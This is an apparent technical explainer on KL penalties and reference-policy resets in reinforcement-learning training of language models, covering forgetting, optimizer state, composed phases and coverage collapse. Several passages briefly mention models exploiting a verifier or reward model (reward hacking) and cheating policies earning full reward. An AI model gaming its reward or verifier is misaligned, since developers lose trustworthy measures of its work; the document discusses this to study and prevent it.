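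The best predictor of forgetting was KL(start, π) on the new task, which reverses the order of the arguments in the penalty and is averaged over the starting model's outputs. A quadratic curve in KL(start, π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both training methods. The divergence in the penalty's order explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the best predictor explained 71%.

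Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network for a more direct test. They worked out which correct answers would keep the network closest to its starting point, and used them as labels for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as that network had. In this setting, forgetting therefore depended more on which answers the network learned to give than on the training method.

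Reinforcement learning might move the model less than supervised fine-tuning because it trains on the model's own responses, or because it lowers the probability of wrong ones. A comparison on the science task tested these explanations separately. An algorithm that sampled from the current model but learned only from right answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used wrong answers but took all its examples from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The advantage therefore came from training on the model's own responses.

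The theory starts from the result for a single prompt described earlier: among all policies that are always right, the closest to the start is the starting policy conditioned on being correct. Sampling responses and discarding the wrong ones produces exactly this policy. If the starting policy is right with probability z, the distance is log(1/z). *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) extends this to a success rate α below 1. The closest policy keeps the original proportions among right responses and among wrong ones, and its distance is

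α log( α/z ) + (1 − α) log( (1 − α)/(1 − z) )

A real policy may be unable to represent that distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore describe training as repeating two steps, keeping the correct responses and then moving to the closest policy that the model can represent. They prove that, under certain conditions, this ends at the successful policy closest to the starting policy. One condition, which neural networks do not generally satisfy, is that the set of possible policies is convex, so that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set.

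Ordinary gradient training may not reach this minimum, even in a simple case. In the earlier example with four responses, the reference was right 40% of the time. The closest policy with 99% accuracy is 0.86 nats from the reference. The policy that follows the rule from Li, Pandey and Chen is about 1.04 nats from it, which is close to the minimum, as the razor predicts. The extra distance arises because training also shifts probability from the rarer right answers to the most common one.

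More importantly, the razor describes a preference for the policy closest to the starting model among those that earn the full reward. If every such policy the network can represent is far from the starting model, training has to move far to reach one. If the verifier accepts cheating, the closest policy may be one that cheats. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism by which movement on a new task damages old abilities, and that they had not tested the relationship in the largest models.

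### Tests of the razor in 2026

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had used tasks too familiar to the model, so they trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent datasets of questions about images, one after another. The topics included medical pictures, navigation and financial charts.

When Luo and colleagues trained without a penalty, accuracy averaged 59.3% on tests given just after training on each task, but only 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With a penalty, the averages were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty helped at this model size, but they found no consistent gain in final accuracy across three sizes. GRPO without the penalty also lowered the average on 11 outside benchmarks from 59.5% to 53.1%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 44.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore forgot less than supervised fine-tuning,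 as the razor predicts, but the results contradict the claim that it forgets very little.

They explain the penalty's mixed record by the prompts on which it acts. Training computes the divergence on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on behavior on other prompts. For a score between 0 and 1, they prove that

change in average score on an old task ≤ √( K/2 )

where K is the divergence of whole responses on that old task, averaged over the old policy's responses. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar bound with the arguments in the other order. Luo and colleagues' bound becomes uninformative at 2 nats, when it allows the score to change by the full range. A drift of 0.066 nats per token would reach that in about 30 tokens.

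Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, found that average scores can hide severe forgetting. They trained vision-language models on one task for 600 steps and tested them on ten other benchmarks. For Qwen runs with a KL penalty, they tried β from 0.001 to 0.01. The table gives the largest relative drop in score on any of the ten benchmarks.

| Starting model and training task | No penalty | KL penalty |
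|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, medical images | 67% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, puzzles | 27% | 28% |
| InternVL3.5-1B, medical images | 57% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, medical images | 13% | 53% |

The 67% loss was on a counting benchmark, where accuracy fell from 82.5% to 26.9%. The model's reasoning was still fluent and well structured, but it no longer matched the picture. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the reversal for Gemma may be partly due to chance. In the Qwen medical setting, weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each update, limited the largest loss to 31%, slightly less than with the KL penalty.

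Kumar and colleagues obtained much more consistent results by applying the anchor to different inputs. They feed the model sequences of random tokens and penalize changes in its predictions from those of the frozen starting model. Across three sizes of Qwen3-VL and three tasks, the largest loss ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. These results support anchoring to a reference policy, but suggest that the usual anchor covers too narrow a set of inputs. They also report that text-only models forgot far less than vision-language models, so these losses may overstate the risk for ordinary mathematics training.

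Another result complicates the idea that training on a model's own responses protects it from forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out that these responses change as the model does, even when the set of prompts stays fixed. They collected successful responses from GRPO runs with no KL penalty, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the starting model on them, either in the order the run produced them or in random order.

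The original order caused more forgetting than the shuffled order in all six settings. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B reached 23.2% accuracy with the original order and 26.0% with the shuffled order. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 attempts was 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled order. The model had lost some solutions it could produce earlier in training. Mixing old successful responses into later updates reduced the forgetting, both in this experiment and in actual reinforcement learning.

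Supervised fine-tuning on outside examples can still move a model much further than reinforcement learning does, and how far depends on the source of the examples. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. On one science benchmark outside its training material, the fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

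Distance alone may not predict forgetting either. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which three training methods moved a model almost equally far, by a measure other than KL divergence. The two imitation methods retained 83% and 95% of the old performance, while reinforcement learning retained almost all of it. But the gain on the trained task was small, from 44.8% to 47.2%, so this was a mild test of reinforcement learning.

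### Why the results conflict

The penalty's effect depends on the starting model, and not only on whether that model has been fine-tuned. In Open-Reasoner-Zero's test, a pretrained-only model did better without the penalty. But Kumar and colleagues found that the penalty had opposite effects on two vision-language models trained on the same medical questions, so a result for one model family may not apply to another.

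Tasks differ in how much they reward changes that damage other abilities. The medical dataset has only about 1,400 training questions, and the unpenalized 2-billion-parameter model reached 99.8% accuracy on it. In contrast, Qwen3-VL-4B learned the navigation task with almost no forgetting, even without a penalty. Kumar and colleagues attribute such differences to how much the model can already do and how easily it can memorize the task.

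Whether the penalty appears to help can depend on how long training runs. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the unpenalized model looked better on MathVista early in training, but the penalized one might have looked better later. The strength of the penalty matters at least as much as the length of the run, and the coefficients in these studies range from 0.0001 to 0.1.

Many of the comparisons also do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of slower learning. A penalized model may forget less simply because it has learned less, as the checkpoint at step 120 illustrates. Comparing models with equal accuracy on the trained task is more informative. In the medical experiment with Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy was nearly equal, at 99.8% without the penalty and 99.2% with it, while the largest loss on other tasks was 67% without the penalty and 36% with it. The penalty therefore preserved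 a good deal of the model's other abilities while barely reducing accuracy, though few developers would accept a 36% loss.

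## Resetting the reference policy and the optimizer

Developers who find a KL anchor too restrictive can do a reference reset, which keeps the penalty but replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained. Some clear the optimizer's stored statistics at the same time. NVIDIA calls the combination a hard reset.

### What a reset changes

A hard reset takes place between two updates:

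1. Copy the policy's current weights into the reference policy.
2. Delete the optimizer's running averages of past gradients.
3. Continue training from the same policy.

Copying the policy's weights into the reference makes both models assign the same probability to every token. Every log-ratio is then zero, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. They grow only as training moves the policy away from its new reference.

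Copying the policy into the reference does not change the policy itself, so a model that wrote garbled text before the reset writes it just as often immediately afterwards. But the KL penalty now pulls the policy toward the new reference instead of the old one. In the earlier example, training had lowered a token's probability from 20% under the old reference to 0.1%. With k3 in the loss, the old penalty pushed that probability back up with a weight of 199β whenever the policy sampled the token. After the reset, the reference also gives the token 0.1%, so the penalty no longer pushes its probability up.

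The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. AdamW, which NVIDIA used, keeps two running averages for every parameter. With g for the newest gradient, and with common settings, they are

m = 0.9 · (old m) + 0.1 · g

v = 0.999 · (old v) + 0.001 · g²

and the parameter moves by roughly the learning rate times m/√v. The average m sets the direction, smoothed over about ten updates. The average v tracks the usual size of the gradient over about a thousand updates, so that parameters with large and small gradients move at similar speeds.

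After the reference policy changes, both of the optimizer's averages still reflect gradients of the old objective. The Kimi Team's report *Kimi k1.5* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, explains that the optimizer is cleared because a new reference policy creates a different optimization problem.

The leftover direction fades quickly. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) models momentum as a term that repeats a fixed share of the previous movement at every update. If that share were 0.9 and the gradient fell to zero, the parameters would still move a further nine times the length of their last move. Any part of that motion that came from the old penalty would carry the policy towards the discarded reference. But less than 1% of the old m remains after 44 updates, or 11 of NVIDIA's training steps.

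Old values of v last much longer and probably matter more. Suppose a parameter's gradient is usually about 1 in size and a single batch produces a gradient of 100. Then v jumps from 1 to about 11, and the parameter's steps shrink to 30% of their normal size. A thousand updates later they are still less than half the normal size.

The k3 penalty can produce such spikes. At β = 0.0001, when the policy samples a token that has become a million times less likely than under the reference, the correction has a weight of about 100, compared with about 1 for a typical advantage. Copying the policy's weights into the reference ends these corrections, but the old v would keep slowing updates to the affected parameters. Many training programs limit this effect by capping the size of each gradient.

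Clearing the averages also makes AdamW's steps briefly larger. The first update afterwards moves every parameter by about the full learning rate, in a direction set by one batch. In ordinary training, when gradients are mostly noise, m averages much of the noise away and a typical move is about a quarter of the learning rate. The larger steps might free a stalled policy or disturb a stable one.

### DeepSeek-R1's moving reference

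DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the March 2025 recipes were meant to match, was not anchored to its initial policy either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 and 10,400 training steps, with the latest policy replacing the reference policy every 400 steps. Training therefore consisted of 26 stretches, and in each one the KL penalty measured only how far the policy had moved since the stretch began.

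A step here is one update on 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, each used once, so 400 steps covered 25 rounds of sampling and about 205,000 responses.

DeepSeek explains the moving reference in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Training for long reasoning may take thousands of steps, and the policy can move far from the initial reference in that time. DeepSeek updated the reference to balance how widely the policy could explore against training stability.

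Yu and colleagues made nearly the same observation in *DAPO* but dropped the KL penalty, while DeepSeek kept it and applied it only to the policy's movement since the last reference reset. Neither method limits how far the policy can move from the initial model over the whole run.

The comparison between R1-Zero and the recipes without a penalty is therefore between a weak penalty towards a recent copy and no penalty. It doesn't test a KL anchor, because neither side had one. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a moving reference is compatible with a large gain. The size of its contribution is unknown, because DeepSeek published an ablation of its reward for keeping to one language but not of the moving reference. The most visible jump in accuracy came at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. A reset is unlikely to have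 caused the jump, because that step is halfway between two scheduled resets.

DeepSeek-R1 started from a model fine-tuned on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning. Its first stage of reinforcement learning used the same coefficient and 400-step interval. Resetting the reference matters more here than for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek had deliberately taught the starting model some of its behavior, and after 400 steps the penalty no longer measured distance from that model. DeepSeek protected one part of that behavior through the reward instead. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the team rewarded R1 for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

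Clipping restrained this stage very little. DeepSeek set the clipping range ε to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so a token with a positive advantage could become 11 times as likely within one batch before clipping removed its gradient. DeepSeek reports that a low ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high ε can make training unstable.

A second stage of 1,700 steps kept most of these settings and added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It therefore relied at least partly on a step limit to prevent reward hacking, which was the KL anchor's original purpose.

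### NVIDIA's eight runs

NVIDIA reset the reference policy when training went wrong instead of on a schedule. *Scaling Up RL* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on the team's 32 GPUs. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The penalty coefficient was 0.0001, and the team made four updates for each batch of responses.

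The team kept a KL penalty because its starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, unlike a model that has only been pretrained. It added resets because the KL term came to dominate the loss while the policy's updates shrank.

The KL term can make up most of the GRPO loss without contributing most of the gradient. Advantages within a group average to zero, so the reward part of the loss is close to zero at the start of every batch, however much the policy is learning from it. But with k3, the KL term's gradient can become large when the policy samples tokens that it has made very unlikely, so the team may have been right about the cause.

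The team monitored validation scores, KL divergence, entropy and response length, and intervened when these looked bad. They did a hard reset when validation scores fell markedly or plateaued, sometimes with a sudden rise in KL divergence. Training took eight runs.

| Run | Change | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All tasks except instruction following, limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
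| 2 | Hard reset, otherwise the same setup | Scores kept improving |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | Responses suddenly grew long because the model repeated its answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that did not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains leveled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores and response length rose again |
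| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens, back to 16 responses | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The final model beat the starting model by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, because the starting model had put its answers in a box instead of the required tags. The validation set used to decide when to reset included parts of the final benchmarks, which may have raised the final scores a little.

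These gains come from the whole training recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of the resets. In Runs 6 and 7, the number of responses per prompt doubled at the same time as the resets, and either change could explain why progress resumed. NVIDIA describes a hard reset as an opportunity to change settings, add data and adjust the reward.

Run 2 is better evidence because the team changed only the reference policy and the optimizer's state. When the team extended Run 1 without a reset, the model's score on Codeforces, a benchmark of competition programming problems, fell sharply. With the reset, the score recovered and training continued to improve.

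NVIDIA describes the new reference as "a more recent snapshot" of the policy, but doesn't state whether Run 2 resumed from weights saved before or after the score fell. If it resumed from earlier weights, that alone would restore the score, and the reset would explain only why the score didn't fall again. The comparison also uses only one pair of runs, and scores in this kind of training can vary considerably by chance.

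### Separating the reference from the optimizer

If the reset did help, either the new reference policy or the cleared optimizer state could be responsible. Replacing the reference removed the large corrections that k3 makes for tokens whose probability has fallen close to zero. Clearing the optimizer removed inflated values of v and led to a few unusually large policy updates. The reset also removed k3's pull on tokens that had become more likely, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement because k3 caps that pull at β, which is only 0.0001 here.

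An experiment could separate these effects by continuing one checkpoint with no reset, with only a new reference, with only a cleared optimizer, and with both. NVIDIA did not run this experiment. Recipes without a KL penalty allow a simpler test of the optimizer reset alone, because at β = 0 there is no reference to replace and any benefit must come from clearing the optimizer.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the reference in isolation. It compares a fixed reference with one replaced every 100 updates, on a small artificial problem where gradients can be computed exactly. The run with resets reached a high reward much sooner. Both runs used plain gradient steps with no running averages, so the optimizer had no state to reset. Moving the reference can therefore speed up learning by itself, at least on a problem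 built to be hard for the fixed-reference method. The experiment does not show how much of the effect carries over to a language model trained with AdamW.

Zhang and colleagues trained language models with a periodically updated reference policy so that the trained policy could move well away from its initial checkpoint. Their method beat *DAPO* by up to six points on AIME problems. It also used a corrected KL term and a different form of clipping, so the gain can't be attributed to the reference updates alone.

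### The plateau after 3,000 steps

A later version of NVIDIA's recipe plateaued after about 3,000 steps, even though it still reset the reference policy periodically. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from the plateaued checkpoint in two ways. One run kept the existing recipe, with 16 responses per prompt, while the other used 512 responses per prompt and a quarter as many prompts per step. Both allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, twice the earlier limit.

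| Responses per prompt | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 3,000 steps | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 responses, scores on mathematics and puzzles rose slightly and then fell. With 512 responses, they kept rising, and after 98 hours they were higher than the 16-response run's scores after 134 hours.

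At about 140 hours of training each, the larger groups had a small average advantage of 0.33 percentage points over more than 10,000 test problems. Liu, Lu and colleagues found this highly significant in a paired test, but that test measures variation between problems, not how much the result would change if they repeated the training with a different random seed. They also raised the learning rate for the larger batches and tried no group sizes between 16 and 512, so the experiment doesn't establish that 512 is the right size or that group size alone caused the improvement.

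The result fits the fact that a reset removes a restraint on the policy but adds no information about which responses are right. The recipe discards groups whose responses are all wrong or all right. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a right answer 1.6% of the time, while a group of 512 contains one 40% of the time. In the experiment, the share of responses kept after this filtering rose from 41% to 62%.

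The filter is only part of the explanation, however, because larger groups don't produce more right answers per response. *BroRL* also offers a theory based on unsampled tokens. Raising the probability of some tokens has to lower the probability of others, which can include right tokens missing from the group. A token with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. The proof covers one update to one choice of token, so it supports a plausible mechanism more than it explains the measured gains. Generating large groups also used the hardware more efficiently, nearly doubling the number of responses per second.

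This mechanism also suggests a possible drawback of resets. A fixed reference pulls a correct but rarely sampled token back towards its original probability. After a reset, the penalty pulls it towards the lowered probability instead. If small groups keep lowering the probability of rare solutions, each new reference will assign them less probability.

### A new reference at every iteration

Kimi k1.5 takes this idea to its limit by resetting the reference policy at every iteration. The current model generates responses to a batch of problems and also serves as the reference while the team trains on that batch. The updated model then becomes the reference for the next iteration. The initial model, which had been fine-tuned on long reasoning, was therefore the reference for only the first iteration.

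Each iteration uses the usual penalized objective, with τ in place of β and the model at the start of the iteration as ref. If τ = 1 and the model solves a problem 25% of the time, the target for that iteration is 48%. The next iteration's target is based on the solve rate the model has actually reached.

*Kimi k1.5* does not subtract the penalty from the reward or add k3 to the loss. It uses the fact that at the optimum, τ · log(π/ref) equals the reward minus a constant for each problem. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, with the group's average reward standing in for the constant. Each response then pushes its own probability up or down with a weight of

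reward − average reward − τ · log(π/ref)

When a quarter of the responses in a group are correct, each correct response starts with a weight of 0.75. At τ = 1, that weight falls to zero once the response is about 2.1 times as likely as it was at the start of the iteration.

The group average only approximates the constant. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) finds that this approximation makes updates more cautious, especially when the model solves only a small share of the problems. This helps when a batch contains few right answers, since a large step would rest on little evidence.

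At the start of an iteration the log-ratio is zero, so the penalty has no influence on the first update. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Online Policy Mirror Descent (OPMD)* (2025), a technical note from the developers of a training library, shows that if a recipe makes only one update per iteration, the penalty term drops out, leaving ordinary policy-gradient training with the step size divided by 1 + τ.

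When there are several updates per batch, the penalty restrains the later ones. *Target Policy Optimization* also justifies penalizing distance from the sampling policy as a way to keep the policy close to the data used to compute the advantages. Clipping serves the same purpose. A reference that moves at every iteration is therefore best understood as a limit on the size of each step.

The Kimi Team dealt with faulty rewards by filtering its training problems. It left out multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, because a model can reach an accepted answer to them through wrong reasoning. It then had a model guess the answers to the remaining problems without reasoning, and removed any problem the model got right within eight guesses. The team applied this filter before training, so it works equally well whatever the reference policy is, but it covers only guessing, the loophole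 the team had thought of.

### Choosing when to reset

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | NVIDIA | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reference | Every 400 updates | When scores fell or stalled | Every iteration |
| Optimizer | No clearing reported | Cleared | Cleared |
| Penalty measures movement since | The last scheduled copy | The last intervention | The start of the current iteration |

Resetting the reference policy on a fixed schedule is easy to reproduce and doesn't require anyone to watch the run. But a scheduled reset copies the current policy even if its outputs are becoming less varied or it has begun to exploit the verifier. The new reference will then have the same fault, and the KL penalty will help preserve it.

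Triggered resets keep the reference fixed while training goes well, so the penalty can build up for longer. But the triggers NVIDIA used are also signs that the policy has gone wrong. A sudden rise in KL divergence means the policy has moved quickly away from the reference. Making the current policy the new reference returns the measured divergence to zero but doesn't undo that movement. Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the rise would undo it, so the choice of snapshot matters too.

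A reset could not have fixed the fault in Run 3. The model had started to repeat its answers without stopping, and a reference copied from it would have done the same, so NVIDIA changed the reward instead. The team could do this because the fault showed up in response length, which it was monitoring. Its validation set covered mathematics, programming, science, one kind of puzzle and instruction following. A change in some other behavior, such as how readily the model refuses dangerous requests, would not have prompted a fix and would have passed into the next reference.

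Updating the reference policy at every iteration removes the need to decide when to reset it, and the penalty never grows large enough to stall learning. However, the penalty also no longer pulls the policy towards earlier behavior, even that of the previous day's model. In this respect Kimi's method is closer to the recipes with no penalty than to NVIDIA's.

The penalty's strength and how often the reference is reset depend on each other. Huang and colleagues recommend treating each stretch between resets as a small, strongly penalized problem that training should solve fairly well before the reference moves. They observe that many recipes make only one to four updates per batch, and either leave out the penalty or set it as if the reference would stay fixed. Their recommendation comes from theory and has not been systematically tested on large models.

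Developers can also use a moving reference alongside a fixed one. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Online Policy Mirror Descent (OPMD)* suggests adding a separate penalty for moving away from a fixed policy, such as the fine-tuned starting model, when a developer wants one. The moving reference controls the size of each step, and the fixed one discourages the policy from drifting far over many steps. When the moving reference is also the sampling policy, as in Kimi's method, the software already has its probabilities for every sampled response, so the added overhead is about that of an ordinary KL anchor.

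## How resets add up and why they can help learning

Each stretch of training between resets is a phase. A phase may move the policy only a little, but these movements can add up to a large one. If training finds the exact optimum of every phase, a short formula gives the total movement.

### The composition rule

Write base(y) for the probability of a response y under the starting model. The optimum of the first phase is the usual one, the starting model reweighted by the reward:

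π₁(y) proportional to base(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

A reset makes π₁ the reference, so the second phase applies the same factor again:

π₂(y) proportional to π₁(y) · exp( r(y)/β ), and so to base(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β )

After k phases the policy is

π_k(y) = base(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β ) / Z

with Z again the normalizing constant. This is also the optimum of a single phase with coefficient β/k. Twenty phases at β = 0.1 end exactly where one phase at β = 0.005 would. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove the rule for training with verifiers. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes the same buildup in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

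If the coefficient or the reward changes between phases, the r/β terms from each phase add up in the exponent. An error in an early reward therefore stays in the sum until later rewards outweigh it.

With a right-or-wrong reward, each phase multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). Suppose the starting model is right 10% of the time and β = 1.

| Phases | Right answers | KL moved in that phase, nats | KL from starting model, nats |
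|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

No phase moves the policy by more than 0.12 nats, and the five movements sum to 0.42, yet the policy ends 1.96 nats from the starting model. KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so the square roots of the five movements come closer to adding up. They sum to 1.42, and squaring that gives 2.0, close to the actual 1.96. A developer who logs only the divergence from the current reference will see five small movements, and their sum will understate the divergence from the starting model by a factor of almost five.

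The total divergence from the starting model never shrinks as exact phases accumulate. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that it grows at a rate of k/β times the variance of the reward under the current policy, so growth stops only when all the responses the policy still writes earn the same reward. In the table, the limit is log 10, or 2.30 nats. In the earlier example of one-in-a-billion gibberish, it is 20.7 nats, which the policy would approach after a little more than 21 phases.

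If each phase is solved exactly, two responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio through any number of resets. Shu and colleagues point out that a response the starting model can never produce also stays impossible.

Training in real phases is inexact, and the errors can add up too. Suppose 5% of a model's right answers are garbled, and the error in each phase raises the ratio of garbled to readable right answers by 10%. After 30 phases, that ratio has grown about 17-fold, and almost half of the right answers are garbled.

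### A test against weaker penalties

If the composition rule held in real training, resets would be unnecessary, because a developer could get the same policy by choosing a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on models that summarize Reddit posts. They treated a large reward model's judgments as the true reward, using them to label training data for a smaller reward model and to score the finished policies. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a fixed reference, no value of β they tried reached the true score of the run with resets.

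They also compared the two methods on other models and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table gives the share of responses that the judge preferred to a reference response.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
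| Instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four summary comparisons, but made little difference or did harm on general instructions. The instruction runs stopped early, at their best win rate in training. This may have prevented some of the late exploitation of the reward model that resets would otherwise have reduced.

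Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to what happens late in a phase. Once the reward stops rising, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flat region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. In their runs, the reward model's scores matched the true judge's more closely in such regions, so the next phase began with a more accurate reward. This effect requires training well past the point where the reward stalls. They acknowledge that resets need many more updates, so the longer training may account for part of the gain. Their explanation gives less reason to expect resets to help when an exact answer checker supplies the reward.

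The number of phases also affects how much data a method needs. Shu and colleagues study a method that samples responses from the reference, weights each one by exp(r/β), and fine-tunes the model on the weighted set. Very uneven weights waste most of the samples. In the 10% example, reaching 94% accuracy in one phase takes β = 0.2, and 100 responses from the starting model are worth only about 11 equally weighted ones. With five phases at β = 1 and new responses in each, every 100 responses are worth at least 78. Ordinary reinforcement learning already keeps sampling from the current policy, so adding phases saves it less data.

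### How coverage collapses

Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that applies even when the reward is exact. It starts from how readily a model produces an optimal response, meaning one that earns the highest reward available for its prompt. They measure this coverage by

C(π) = average, over prompts, of 1 / π(optimal responses)

For a single prompt, this is the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so a low C means good coverage. Hard prompts dominate the average across prompts. If a model answers one prompt optimally half the time and another 1% of the time, C for the two prompts is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. A prompt the model can never answer optimally makes C infinite.

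If a model has C = 6 on a single prompt, sampling 24 responses and keeping the best gives an optimal one about 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues ask whether training can make similarly good use of such a model. They call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and updates it needs is bounded by a polynomial in C, 1/error and the complexity of the set of possible policies.

REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method underlying PPO and GRPO, fails this test. A small example from the paper shows why. A prompt has one response A with a reward of 1, one response B with a reward of 0.8, and 100 other responses with a reward of 0. The policy has a separate adjustable log-weight for each response, and the gradients are exact, so sampling noise and interference between prompts have no effect.

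Without a penalty, each update changes a response's log-weight by

(learning rate) × (its probability) × (its reward − average reward)

The starting model writes A 6.25% of the time and B 33.3% of the time. At a learning rate of 1, the first update adds 0.042 to A's log-weight and 0.157 to B's. A has the higher reward, but B gains more because it is more than five times as common. Each worthless response is so rare that its log-weight hardly moves.

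| Policy | A (reward 1) | B (reward 0.8) | Worthless | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.25% | 33.3% | 60.4% | 0.33 |
| After 1 update, no penalty | 6.16% | 36.9% | 57.0% | 0.36 |
| After 10 updates, no penalty | 3.5% | 71.7% | 24.8% | 0.61 |
| After 1 exact phase, β = 1.28 | 10.0% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0.47 |
| After 10 exact phases, β = 1.28 | 47.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% | 0.89 |
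| After 30 exact phases, β = 1.28 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0% | 0.99 |

After ten updates without a penalty, the average reward has nearly doubled while the chance of the optimal response has almost halved, which Huang and colleagues call coverage collapse.

Recovery is slow because the size of each update depends on the probability of A. Suppose A has fallen to 0.1% and B makes up nearly all the rest. A still has an advantage of 0.2, but this is multiplied by A's probability of 0.001, so each update adds only 0.0002 to A's log-weight. A takes about 1,250 updates to reach 0.2%. If A had fallen to 0.001%, doubling would take about 125,000 updates. The reward stays near 0.8 throughout.

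In Theorem 2.1, Huang and colleagues construct a similar problem with C = 6 for any allowed error ε up to 1/64. A earns 1 and has a probability of 1/6, B earns 1 − 3ε and has a probability of 1/3, and at least 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining probability. The policy can come within ε of the highest reward and stay there only after a collapse in which C grows exponentially in 1/√ε. This holds with no penalty and with a KL penalty of any strength towards the starting model.

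The proof gives explicit minimums for the number of updates. At a learning rate of 0.2, they are:

| Allowed error ε | Penalty towards a fixed reference | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | about 680 | about 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | about 57 billion | about 10²⁷⁰ |

These are lower limits, so they do not prove that adding a penalty speeds up learning. They also concern very small differences in reward. At an error of 0.01 the limits are trivial, and at 0.001 the two good responses earn 1 and 0.997, so a policy stuck on B would lose only 0.003. The example with rewards of 1 and 0.8 is better evidence that collapse could matter in practice, although nobody has proved an exponential delay for it.

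A fixed reference cannot prevent the collapse because its penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy move away from the starting model. In the theorem's problem, a policy can stay within ε of the optimum only if β is at most about 2.2ε, which is 0.022 when ε is 0.01. With that β, if A becomes 100 times less likely than under the reference, the penalty adds only about 0.1 to A's reward, and the update multiplies this by A's tiny probability.

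The theorem assumes the correct gradient of the KL penalty. With GRPO's usual k3 estimate in the loss, the average push to restore A does not fade as A becomes rare, so the proof does not cover that version of the penalty.

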